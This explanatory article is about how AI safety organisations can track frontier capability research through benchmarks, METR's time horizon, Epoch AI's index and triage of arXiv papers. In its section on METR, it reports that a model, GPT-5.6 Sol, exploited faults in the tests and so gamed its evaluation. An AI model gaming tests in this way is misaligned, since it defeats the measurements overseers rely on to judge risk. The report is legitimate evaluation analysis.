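# How AI safety organisations should monitor fast-moving capability research

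## What is capability monitoring, and why do AI safety organisations need it?

Capability monitoring means tracking capability research, which makes artificial intelligence (AI) systems able to do more, so that people who work on the dangers of those systems can prepare in time. This research includes larger training runs, new training methods and better software for AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision). Safety research aims instead to make AI systems behave as people intend, or to limit the harm they can do. In practice the two overlap, since a method that makes a model follow instructions more faithfully also makes it more useful for most purposes, including harmful ones.

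A small number of companies do most of this capability research. They build frontier models, which are among the most capable AI models at a given time, and use internal models that they have not released. Safety organisations work on AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) or AI governance (the laws, standards and institutions around the technology). They include research nonprofits, independent evaluators, policy institutes and government AI institutes. Very few of them train large models, so they hear of advances through papers, product launches, test results or conversations, sometimes months after the companies knew of them.

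An advance in AI matters to a safety organisation mainly if it changes what the staff should be doing. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) recommends that public bodies track, among other things, how long AI systems can work unaided and how well they use software tools, so that they notice when new kinds of harm or dependency become plausible. A nonprofit with five staff can monitor capabilities for the same reason.

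### Four steps

Capability monitoring involves more than reading widely. Someone has to notice that a paper, model or test result exists, work out what it changes for the organisation's concerns, and tell the person whose decision it affects. That person then has to either change the plan or decide, for a reason, to keep it.

In 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models, compared the hacking skills of closed models with those of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The gap is roughly how much warning network defenders get after a dangerous skill first appears in a closed model, before attackers can run a model with the same skill on their own machines.

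Suppose a policy institute advises hospitals on cyberattacks, and its plan assumes eight months of notice. Perhaps nobody there sees the new figure, or an analyst sees it but files it as a story about competition between AI companies. The analyst might understand it and put it in a newsletter that the plan's author never opens. Or the author might read it but leave the plan alone because the next revision is not due until spring. In each case the hospitals keep planning for eight months of notice. They cannot tell which step failed, and the institute very likely cannot either. That makes the problem hard to fix because each failure needs a different remedy. Hiring another person to read papers, for example, would help only if nobody had seen the figure.

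Interpreting results is harder than the example suggests. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, points out that the study of how AI might cause catastrophe is still young and that benchmarks (standard tests with a score) often miss important abilities. A reader who knows the score may therefore still not know how much danger it indicates.

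Britain went through all four steps in public on 30 November 2026. The development was the growing use of AI to build AI. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published that day, describes agents that write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments, while people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. The institute's interpretation was that faster AI research could outpace the ability to measure capabilities, assess risks and develop safeguards. It sent this interpretation in a letter to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, who read the conclusion to a parliamentary committee. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the letter said the institute believed that capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them, but was "highly uncertain"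 about this. The action followed at once, when the Prime Minister's Office announced a Cabinet committee on AI, chaired by Burnham, and a plan for an international agreement in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

The institute is part of the government it advises, and its reader had asked to hear from it. Few safety organisations have these advantages. Even so, a committee and a plan for talks are modest steps, and it is too early to tell what they will lead to.

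### What the findings are for

Safety organisations rely heavily on monitoring to decide which dangers to test for, which research to start or drop, and when to press for a rule. Each decision needs a different lead time, the time between learning of a development and having to respond to it.

Testing needs the least, but its deadlines are firm because an evaluator must have the test ready when the model arrives. *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), records that the US government's testing centre, which is part of NIST, agreed in May 2026 with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before release. Other models arrive without any agreement, on the developer's own schedule. According to NIST, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026 and its successor,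 GLM-5.3, on 14 August. An evaluator who saw something worrying in the first model had a little over eight weeks to build a test for it before the second was released.

A research project takes much longer to produce results, and models improve while people raise money, hire, run experiments and write up. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, found performance in some tested areas doubling every eight months. If that rate held, a two-year project would finish when systems were eight times as strong on the same measure as those it was designed around. Whoever chooses the project therefore needs an estimate of where capabilities will be in two years, not just a snapshot of today's models. Monitoring also gives an organisation reasons to stop a project. By October 2026 the institute had concluded, in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026),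 that progress had outpaced several practices for managing risk, and that risks were now emerging earlier, while companies were still developing a model. After that, an organisation would need to reconsider a research programme that dealt only with finished products.

Rules take the longest. Burnham wants the G20 group of large economies to agree a compact on AI in 2027, but the leaders' summit is in November of that year, almost twelve months after the warning. Even then, a compact would not yet be law anywhere, and Burnham conceded that the world could not wait for the summit. *The Closing Window* argues that governments need to know when to restrain development before catastrophically dangerous systems exist, and even before there are systems that could automate AI research. Evidence at that stage is bound to be thin. David Collingridge described the general problem in *The Social Control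 of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young and easy to steer, nobody can foresee its harms well, and by the time the harms are plain, it is hard to change. An organisation that waits for proof before pressing for a rule will usually be late, but acting sooner will sometimes mean pressing for the wrong rule. Monitoring cannot remove that choice, but earlier detection leaves more time to gather better evidence before making it.

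One could object that capability monitoring is a poor use of effort because AI is so hard to predict. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) gives good reasons for this objection. Experts' estimates of when particular advances will come differ by orders of magnitude, new abilities can appear abruptly, and even the most likely scenario will probably not happen as predicted. On this view, governments do better to identify which response capabilities would be useful across many possible futures, as Britain already does for other emergencies, than to rely on one forecast.

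The argument is a stronger objection to forecasting than to monitoring. The same paper is fairly favourable towards "if-then commitments", in which an AI company promises to take a stated safety measure if a model shows a stated ability. Such a pre-agreed response depends on somebody noticing signs of that ability. General preparations also require monitoring, since somebody has to decide when to use them. The argument does rightly rule out a monitoring team that spends its year refining a single prediction.

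### The proposal of 2021 and the bodies at work in 2026

The best-known case for monitoring AI capabilities systematically dates from August 2021. In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, Whittlestone and Clark (2021) proposed that governments build a permanent capacity to measure AI and track it over time. Jess Whittlestone was then at the University of Cambridge, and Jack Clark at the AI company Anthropic. They argued that facial recognition and deepfakes (convincing fake video made with AI) had caught governments off guard, and that officials' usual way of learning about AI, convening experts, was too slow and haphazard.

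Whittlestone and Clark's definitions are still useful. They define measurement as gathering information that reduces uncertainty about something, and monitoring as doing this repeatedly to detect changes. They wanted governments to apply both to systems already in use and to research still under way. For research, officials could count papers by subfield, follow benchmark scores, and estimate the computing power, data and money behind each result. A jump in publications on AI for cyberattack, for instance, might prompt a government to spend more on defence. Whittlestone and Clark thought estimates of computing power, data and money might sometimes give earlier warning than performance scores.

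They also acknowledged that a government might set up a measurement body that was not connected to the right parts of government and did not produce the information that particular decisions required. Such a body would carry out only two of the four steps, detection and interpretation. To avoid this, they recommended starting with small pilot projects, each for a named official with a clear need. They predicted that if governments did nothing, companies would deploy harmful systems unchecked, surprised politicians would pass hurried laws, and industry would fund measurement that suited its own interests.

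The proposal rested on two assumptions that now look weak. The first was that the field publishes most of what it does. Whittlestone and Clark said in a footnote that governments should look at what is commercially available and seek only what an ordinary customer could learn, although elsewhere they allowed for confidential exchanges about security threats. Less than two years later, OpenAI released GPT-4 and withheld its size, its training method and the computing power behind it. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, cited this in its 2023 follow-up, *Keeping an eye on AI*, as a reason for governments not to depend on what developers choose to disclose. It also found that the UK still had no adequate means of tracking AI. The second assumption was that the technologies of the near future would first be publicly visible for years, as computer vision had been. A model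 released eight weeks after its predecessor leaves much less time to prepare.

Governments built this capacity and went further than the proposal in one respect, as their institutes now test some models before public release. The main bodies as of December 2026 are listed below.

- The UK's AI Security Institute has evaluated more than 30 models since November 2023, and for its first two years, as it explains in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, shared the results mainly with government and the companies.
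- The US centre, now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, tests American and Chinese models from within the Commerce Department, though according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) its staff have had a request to report informally to a White House office.
- Independent evaluators, such as the American nonprofit METR, test models for dangerous abilities, often by arrangement with the company concerned.
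- Data groups collect figures on papers, models, chips and spending; among them are Epoch AI and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, which runs an Emerging Technology Observatory.
- Forecasters, for example on the prediction platform Metaculus, put dates and probabilities on advances that have not happened yet.

The list is longer than it would have been in 2021, but the bodies are stronger at some of the four steps than at others. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), a comparison of countries, found the most progress in setting up institutions and less in technical evaluation and in checking that developers comply. The bodies also differ in speed. CSET held an expert workshop in July 2025 on how far AI could automate AI research, and published *When AI Builds AI*, which reports the points of agreement and dispute, in January 2026.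 Half a year is quick for a policy institute, but it is most of a doubling period at the rate the AI Security Institute measured.

### Three older practices

None of these bodies has a long record. The oldest government institute is three years old, so no one can yet judge how many of its warnings were right or what it missed. Three older practices have been used for similar tasks for decades, and researchers have studied their failures at length.

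In corporate technology scouting, a company's staff or paid contacts look for outside technologies that matter to it and report them. Intelligence warning is the part of intelligence work that tries to tell leaders about an attack or crisis before it happens. Horizon scanning is a structured, repeated search for early signs of developments that may matter later. Governments and health services use it, and the Ada Lovelace Institute discusses it as one way for regulators to watch AI in their own sectors.

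Companies scout for technologies to buy, license or copy, while safety organisations watch for advances they need to prepare for. When scouting leads to a contract, the company eventually learns whether it made money. The best result a safety organisation can expect is a test that was ready on time or a harm that did not occur, and it is difficult to claim credit for either. Companies can also miss many technologies, because one good find may cover the cost of the whole search, whereas a safety organisation that misses a single advance may have missed the one that mattered.

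Intelligence warning is much closer in purpose to AI monitoring, and its analysts also have to deal with secrets. But military opponents hide their plans and plant false ones, whereas AI companies keep secrets largely for commercial reasons and publicise their successes. Warning analysts mostly watch for an event, such as an invasion, while a dangerous AI capability may build up gradually over several model releases.

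Horizon scanning is the closest to capability monitoring in subject, but AI capabilities change faster than the technologies it usually tracks. A health service can look up upcoming medicines in public registers of clinical trials, and a new drug usually spends years in trials before it reaches patients. AI has no comparable public register of models in training. In 2023 the Ada Lovelace Institute suggested a small step towards one, urging the British government to ask frontier companies to tell the government whenever they began a large training run.

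## What can outsiders see of frontier AI research?

Without a register of models in training, outsiders have to infer what companies are doing from what those companies publish, sell, build and accidentally reveal. The table lists the main kinds of evidence.

| Source | What it shows | When it arrives | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers and preprints (papers posted before peer review) | How a method works | Months after the work, sometimes after the product | Companies hold back what gives them an advantage, and many published methods fail at larger scale |
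| Model releases and system cards | What a finished model can do | On release day, when the company's staff may have used it for months | The developer chooses the tests and the headline |
| Benchmark results | How models compare on the same tasks | The same day from developers, weeks later from independent testers | Developers can train for the test, and a full score hides further progress |
| Computing capacity and spending | How large a training run a company could afford | Often a year or more before the models that use it | The same chips also serve customers |
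| Hiring and staff moves | Which projects a company wants to expand | Before there are results | A burst of hiring may mean that the company is behind |
| Leaks and rumours | That a project exists | Sometimes months before release | Little detail, from people with motives of their own |

A release tells outsiders the most, because independent testers can then try the model. The developer usually also publishes a system card describing the model's tests and risks, but more people read the announcement. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, its 2026 announcement of a new model, reports near-perfect scores on three hard tests: 98% on the top tier of FrontierMath (research-level mathematics), 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 (unfamiliar puzzles) and 100% on ExploitBench (attacks on software flaws). The last score does not mean that the model can break into almost anything. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, an outside analysis,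 the same model scored 39.0% on a version of ExploitBench rebuilt from the previous three months' vulnerabilities, and 42.4% on a harder test called ExploitGym. These lower scores are more useful to an organisation that advises on cyberattacks, because they leave room for the next model to do better.

Computing capacity gives outsiders the earliest notice of advances in capability, as Whittlestone and Clark hoped it sometimes would. Large data centres take a long time to build and are hard to hide, and Epoch AI publishes data on them. But outsiders cannot tell from these data what a company is using its chips for, and better software can make a model more capable without any new construction.

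Recruitment is harder to interpret. In mid-2025 Meta offered very large pay packages to researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other rivals. Its latest model had been poorly received that spring, so the offers were probably as much a sign of current weakness as of future strength.

Rumours can give outsiders lead time. In November 2023 Reuters reported that OpenAI researchers had warned the company's board about a discovery, and that some staff saw promise in a project called Q*, which could solve school-level mathematics problems. Ten months later OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and later reports linked it to Q*. But an evaluator who believed the rumour in 2023 would not have known what test to build.

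### Do the companies publish less than before?

Papers are the main public source on how new methods work, so outsiders lose a lot if companies stop publishing them. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind, long one of the more open laboratories, had tightened its internal vetting and could hold back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, in which researchers at Stanford and other universities score AI companies on what they disclose, gave an average of 40 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier. Some of that fall may be because the researchers had revised the criteria and added companies. For 2026, the evidence is mostly individual examples. For instance, Artificial Analysis, which compares commercial models, notes that OpenAI has not disclosed the size of GPT-6 Astra.

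The leading companies seem to publish less about how they build models and more about how the models perform. In 2026, for example, OpenAI and Google released figures on how AI performs in their own staff's work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses these figures to criticise outside forecasts. Some developers of open-weight models still describe their training in detail, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did for its R1 model in January 2025.

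Company secrecy weakens one of the indicators that Whittlestone and Clark recommended, the number of papers in each subfield. A fall in papers on a training technique could mean that researchers have given it up, or that it has started to work and companies have stopped publishing on it.

### METR's time horizon

Because less is published about methods, outsiders depend more on measuring finished models. The best-known measure is METR's time horizon, which rates a model by the length of the tasks it can complete, based on how long they take a human expert. It does not measure how long an AI agent can work alone, and agents that succeed are usually several times faster than people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure.

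1. METR collects self-contained tasks that a computer can mark. The suite it used for most of 2026 has 228, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.
2. It pays skilled professionals to attempt them and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates.
3. It connects the model to suitable tools, adjusts the set-up on a small separate group of tasks, and then runs the model six times on each task in the main set. Reviewers look for runs in which the model cheated.
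4. It fits a curve to the results. In simplified form, the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t is p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^s), where s describes how sharply success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon.
5. It plots h against each model's release date and fits an exponential trend, which gives a doubling time.

The same curve gives a horizon for any other success rate. At 80%, (t/h)^s equals one quarter, so the horizon is h divided by 4^(1/s). The choice of rate can change which model has the longer horizon. The values below come from METR's data file, as reproduced in Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

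| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | 6.4 hours (3.9–11.6) | 90 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version (April 2026) | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours |

At a 50% success rate, Claude Opus 4.6 handles tasks almost twice as long as Gemini 3.1 Pro. At 80% it is slightly behind, because its success rate declines more gradually as tasks get longer (s is about 0.6, against 0.95 for Gemini). The intervals overlap, so neither ranking is certain. Still, an organisation worried about attackers who can retry without limit should look at the 50% column, while one asking what work people will hand over unsupervised should look at the 80% column.

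The latest values come from a new version with longer and more open-ended tasks, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published for METR on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, puts GPT-6 Astra's horizon at about a human working week and the doubling time at 3.6 months. At that rate the horizon grows tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold at the seven-month doubling time in METR's first chart, from March 2025.

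Even people close to the data underestimated this. Cotra, who works at METR, forecast in January that the horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026, with an 80th percentile of around 40 hours. By early March she thought this much too conservative (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). If a working week is 40 hours, the November figure is at about her 80th percentile, though on a different set of tasks.

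By the spring, the older suite no longer had enough hard tasks. Only five of its 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer, according to Metavert, and METR treats any horizon above 16 hours as unreliable. The human times are also least reliable for the longest tasks. When METR (2026) released the suite in January, it had timed people on just 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. METR added no new model to its public page between 8 May and at least 6 October, a gap longer than a doubling period. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 were among the models without a figure. Even a normal evaluation takes one to two weeks or longer.

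Cheating can also make a model's abilities hard to measure. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited faults in the tests more often than any public model METR had run on its standard set-up. METR estimated the model's time horizon at 11.3 hours if those runs counted as failures, 71 hours if they were left out, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR did not consider any of these estimates robust.

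Two outside checks suggest how reliable METR's time horizon series is. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI systems. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The trend also depends on the choice of tasks: when METR changed its task suite in January, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. So the growth rate is more reliable than any single horizon,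 but a safety organisation should not plan around a difference of a few weeks in the doubling time.

Real work also includes tasks that a computer cannot mark. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

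### Epoch AI's Capabilities Index

Epoch AI deals with the shortage of hard tests by combining results from 41 benchmarks in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who took different exams. If models A and B took one test, and models B and C took another, B's results on both make it possible to place all three on one scale.

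Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives a model's expected score on a benchmark as 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))), where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%, and the slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point. WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model at 150 on the index should score 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI. Raising the expected score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 points of capability on WeirdML and 13 on ARC-AGI, so ARC-AGI separates similar models well but gives little information about models far above or below its difficulty.

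Epoch AI estimates all these quantities together from the scores alone. It includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%. The scale is arbitrary, and Epoch AI defines it by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5.

Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on Epoch AI's index, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 162. Two newer models, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, have since taken the top places. When Epoch AI launched the index, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon. At that rate, GPT-6 Astra's 16-point lead over GPT-5 would be 3.2 doublings. METR's January figure for GPT-5 was 214 minutes, so GPT-6 Astra's horizon would be about 33 hours, which is not far from the working week in METR's November update. This agreement modestly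 supports both series, since they measure overlapping skills.

Epoch AI acknowledges that developers may distort the index by reporting only flattering scores, which it offsets with its own tests and independent leaderboards, or by training for particular benchmarks. It suspects that developers of open-weight models train for benchmarks more aggressively, in which case those models are further behind closed ones than they appear on the index. A policy institute that relies on this gap would then underestimate how much warning it has. Past scores can also shift whenever Epoch AI adds data.

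A single number also hides uneven skills. Astra scored 170 on mathematics but 164 on software engineering, where Fable 5.1 had 167. noze found that Astra ranked only fourth on Artificial Analysis's composite index. Epoch AI describes its scale as linear, so a ten-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on it. Lewis (2026) disagrees in *General capability*, arguing that, as with IQ, the spacing of the points comes from the assumptions of the statistical model that produced them. The objection seems right, so a steeper line on Epoch's chart is weaker evidence of faster progress than it looks.

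Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of employees, including the two at the top of Epoch's index. Naam calculates that time horizons extrapolated from that index to METR's scale, at 80% success, are 33 times the figure OpenAI reports for its internal work and 41 times Google's. He is comparing tidy test problems with messy research, so the gap does not show that either series measures its own tasks wrongly, but it is a good reason not to read "a working week" as a week of an experienced employee's job. METR gives the same warning, since its tasks are closer to what a new hire without background knowledge could do in that time.

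### How far ahead are the internal models?

Neither public series covers companies' internal models. The clearest comparison between public and internal models comes from METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of 19 May 2026, which covers the month to 16 March. According to Metavert, METR put the 50% horizon at about 12 hours for the public frontier and probably 16 hours or more for internal models. At 80% success, the horizons were about 1.5 hours for public models and 3 to 4 hours for internal ones.

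At METR's doubling time of 129 days, the gap from 12 to 16 hours takes nearly eight weeks to close, and the gap from 1.5 hours to 3 or 4 takes four to six months. So the internal lead in early 2026 was perhaps two to six months, with wide errors on every number. METR's public page first showed a figure above 16 hours on 8 May, when METR added the early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

Later evidence is more fragmentary. In November METR published an assessment of how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic in October. According to Newsroom America, METR found that AI might be doubling the pace of progress there. METR had to redact much of the assessment. One chart sets unnamed Anthropic models beside public ones, and in *dprkay's Shortform*, a reader's notes on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) tries to identify the unnamed models. Two of them share dates with public models and differ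 from them by 1.6 to 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress at the chart's trend. dprkay takes these to be versions of the same underlying models. Outsiders cannot check this guess against Epoch AI's public scores. According to a reference page titled *Epoch AI*, Anthropic's scores are not directly comparable with the public ones because Anthropic adapted the index for internal use and added hundreds of benchmarks, most of them its own.

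Companies also hold measurements that have no public counterpart. OpenAI's data on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text (lower is better), show progress departing from its earlier trend. Epoch's index and the MCI index show no such break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's hypothesis, published on 5 December, that models differ in how well they use additional output, so better prediction may not carry over to test scores. METR reviewed the note containing this hypothesis less than its usual reports. Until this is settled, outsiders have reasonable measures that conflict on whether progress has recently sped up.

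### Does public measurement do harm?

Some people who work on AI safety think that measuring general capabilities in public makes the problem worse. They argue that developers and investors can act on a rising curve faster than anyone else, and that the curve shows them more money will buy more capable systems. A well-known curve can also become a target. The semiconductor industry came to treat Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, as a schedule to keep. Measurement also takes up skilled people who might otherwise work on restraining AI, and it can be mistaken for action.

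There is some evidence for this. In January 2026 two partners at Sequoia Capital, a large venture capital firm, cited METR's work when they named the performance of long-running agents as the exponential trend to bet on. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* cites a Google DeepMind engineer who described METR's benchmark as many people's introduction to the case that AI will matter greatly. Google DeepMind paid for the paper behind Epoch AI's index, and Anthropic found the index useful enough to build its own version.

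A common argument for shared tests is that policy needs numbers that governments, companies and critics can all inspect. Investors and developers have other information, such as sales figures and internal tests, but a ministry may have little beyond what is public. In *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, foxphilip points out that METR's chart is a key reference for the International AI Safety Report, which summarises the science for governments. Shared tests also have a direct use in safety decisions. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes in *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) how developers compare a new model with older ones to decide whether it needs deeper testing for dangerous abilities. In June, when its own test had failed to give a usable number, METR relied partly on the long-term trend to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI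 research.

The dates count against the claim that the chart drives the progress it records. METR published it in March 2025, but the seven-month doubling fits models going back to 2019. Growth has been faster since 2024, but that period includes months before and after publication, so the data cannot show whether the chart contributed. Most of the evidence on either side is people citing the numbers, which does not show that an investor or a minister would have decided differently without them.

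The objection that measurement displaces other work is harder to dismiss, because it depends on what the same staff would have done instead. It applies to organisations that produce general measures, but hardly at all to those that only read them. A nonprofit considering another broad index should be able to name a decision that existing indexes cannot inform. A narrower test, such as whether a model can exploit recently discovered software flaws, is easier to justify because regulators can use it to decide what to prepare for, and investors have much less use for it.

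## How can a small team find the few papers that matter?

Indexes and time horizons measure how capable finished models are. Finding out what might make the next ones better requires reading research papers, but researchers now post far more than any safety organisation could read.

### How many papers there are

Most AI researchers post their work on arXiv, a free online archive that also covers physics, mathematics and other subjects. The archive received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, according to *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026), a post on its official blog. It had received 20,569 in September 2024 and 9,869 in September 2016, so the monthly total took eight years to double and then only two years to nearly double again. Submissions to the archive's artificial intelligence category rose more than sixfold between 2024 and 2026, while other categories roughly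 doubled, according to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (闻乐, 2026).

It is hard to say exactly how many of these are AI papers, because authors file them under several headings. *Article statistics for 2025* gives 136,823 papers for computer science as a whole, and the monthly count rose from 8,432 in January to a peak of 13,732 in October. MoClaw, a software vendor, counted 147,565 papers in four AI-related categories over a later twelve-month period, or about 12,300 a month, though it may have counted some twice.

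*Authors and titles for July 2026* lists at least 4,580 papers in the artificial intelligence category, most of which have nothing to do with frontier models. The first 50 include work on air traffic control, advice for farmers, radiology reports and slide design. The tenth is the model card for Seed2.0, a large model from the Chinese company ByteDance. A safety organisation would want to see that one, and perhaps two or three of the other 49.

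Conferences are no easier to follow. AAAI, which met in January 2026, reviewed 23,680 papers for its main track and accepted 4,167. ICLR, which met in April, had about 19,500 submissions. NeurIPS, usually the largest machine-learning conference, had 21,575 valid submissions last year and accepted 5,290, according to *NeurIPS 2025 Decision Storm*, a forum post by root. Acceptance is a poor filter because it comes months after most authors have posted their papers, and it is partly luck. In 2021 the NeurIPS organisers sent 882 submissions to two separate committees, which disagreed on 23% of them. The organisers estimated that a second round of reviewing would have changed about half the list of accepted papers.

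Nobody knows exactly how much of the new literature AI has written. A July 2026 analysis of 12,750 arXiv papers flagged about 32% of new submissions as machine-written, using a detector that had flagged only 0.4% of papers from 2021 and 2022. Pangram Labs, which sells a detector, examined the ICLR 2026 submissions and judged about 1% to be wholly AI-generated and 9% to be more than half AI-generated. These results need not conflict, since the two analyses cover different papers and use different thresholds for calling a paper machine-written. NeurIPS (2026) requires that people write substantially all of each submission to its track for position papers, which argue for a view.

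A good result is just as useful to a monitor if a machine wrote it up, but a polished abstract no longer shows that somebody took trouble over the work. The archive's staff also complain of thin papers and of "salami" papers, which split one study into several. Since 1 October they have limited each person to two submissions a month, counting rejected ones. October's total was still about 42,000, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). Avasthi (2026) objects that the cap ties the amount of science on record to the hours that volunteer moderators can spare. If productive teams respond by publishing elsewhere, monitors will have more places to look.

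### The arithmetic of triage

Suppose a team faces 10,000 AI papers, slightly less than a month's output by MoClaw's count, and 20 of them matter, meaning they should change something the organisation is doing. The number 20 is only illustrative. Suppose also that the team's first filter, which might be a keyword search, a junior analyst or an AI model, catches 90% of the papers that matter and wrongly flags 5% of the rest.

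That sounds like a good filter, and it does sort about 95% of the papers correctly. But 90% of 20 is 18, while 5% of the other 9,980 is 499. The team gets 517 papers, of which 18 matter, so precision is 3.5%. In general, if b is the share of all papers that matter, r the filter's recall and f the share of irrelevant papers it wrongly flags,

precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b)).

When only 0.2% of papers matter, the number of flagged papers depends mostly on how often the filter flags irrelevant ones. For half the flagged papers to matter, the filter would have to flag fewer than one in 500 irrelevant papers.

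The team then adds a second reader, who keeps 80% of the good papers and 5% of the bad ones, and perhaps a third who performs equally well.

| Stage | Papers left | Of which matter | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 10,000 | 20 | 0.2% | 100% |
| After the first filter | 517 | 18 | 3.5% | 90% |
| After a second reader | 39 | 14 | 37% | 72% |
| After a third reader | 13 | 12 | 90% | 58% |

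Each added filter raises precision but lowers recall. Nearly all of the final 13 papers are important, so whoever receives them will be impressed, but they won't be able to tell from the list that eight other important papers are missing. To find that out, the team has to check a sample of the papers the filters rejected.

A team can also run two filters and keep whatever either of them flags. If the filters make their mistakes independently, recall rises from 90% to 99%, but the pile grows from 517 papers to 993. At three minutes an abstract, the extra papers take about 24 hours to check and yield on average 1.8 more that matter, or roughly 13 hours for each. That may be worthwhile for a safety organisation, though a company scouting for technologies to license might reasonably decline. The gain is much smaller if the filters make the same mistakes. Two keyword searches built by the same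 person will both miss a paper that uses a new term for a new method, so the second search adds work but finds almost nothing new.

If a team rejects a paper that matters, other researchers will usually cite it or build on it, so the team has a fair chance of finding it by screening its rejects again after three months. The team still loses lead time, and because METR's time horizon is doubling about every four months, a three-month delay lasts most of a doubling. That is a bigger problem for an evaluator building a test than for an institute drafting a law.

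### What overload does to readers

The table assumes that readers catch the same share of important papers however rare those papers are. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner tested this kind of assumption for visual search in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005). They asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images, a task modelled on airport baggage screening. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when one image in a hundred did. These percentages will not carry over to reading abstracts, but only one paper in 500 matters in the example above, so a person who reads the raw list may well do worse than the 90% or 80% assumed. This is a reason to let a machine make the first pass, so that important papers are less rare in the pile people read.

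Overload also changes what people choose. In *Distant Search, Narrow Attention* (2015), Piezunka and Dahlander studied 105,127 suggestions that 922 organisations had received after inviting them from outsiders. Asking the public is a way to hear ideas that an organisation's own staff would not have had. But the organisations paid more attention to suggestions that were close to what they already knew, for example in content, and this preference was stronger when they had more suggestions to deal with.

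In the study, organisations' preference for familiar suggestions grew with the number of suggestions they received. If familiar suggestions were simply better or easier to carry out, that could explain a constant preference, but it would not easily explain a growing one. The study is observational, though, and organisations that attract many suggestions may differ from the others in ways the data do not show. The suggestions were also addressed to the organisations, mostly by people who wanted something from them, whereas machine-learning papers are not written for policy institutes. Still, the result matters for monitoring, because a team with too much to read will probably keep the papers that resemble last year's important ones. One remedy is to reserve part of the reading time for flagged papers that fit none of the team's existing topics.

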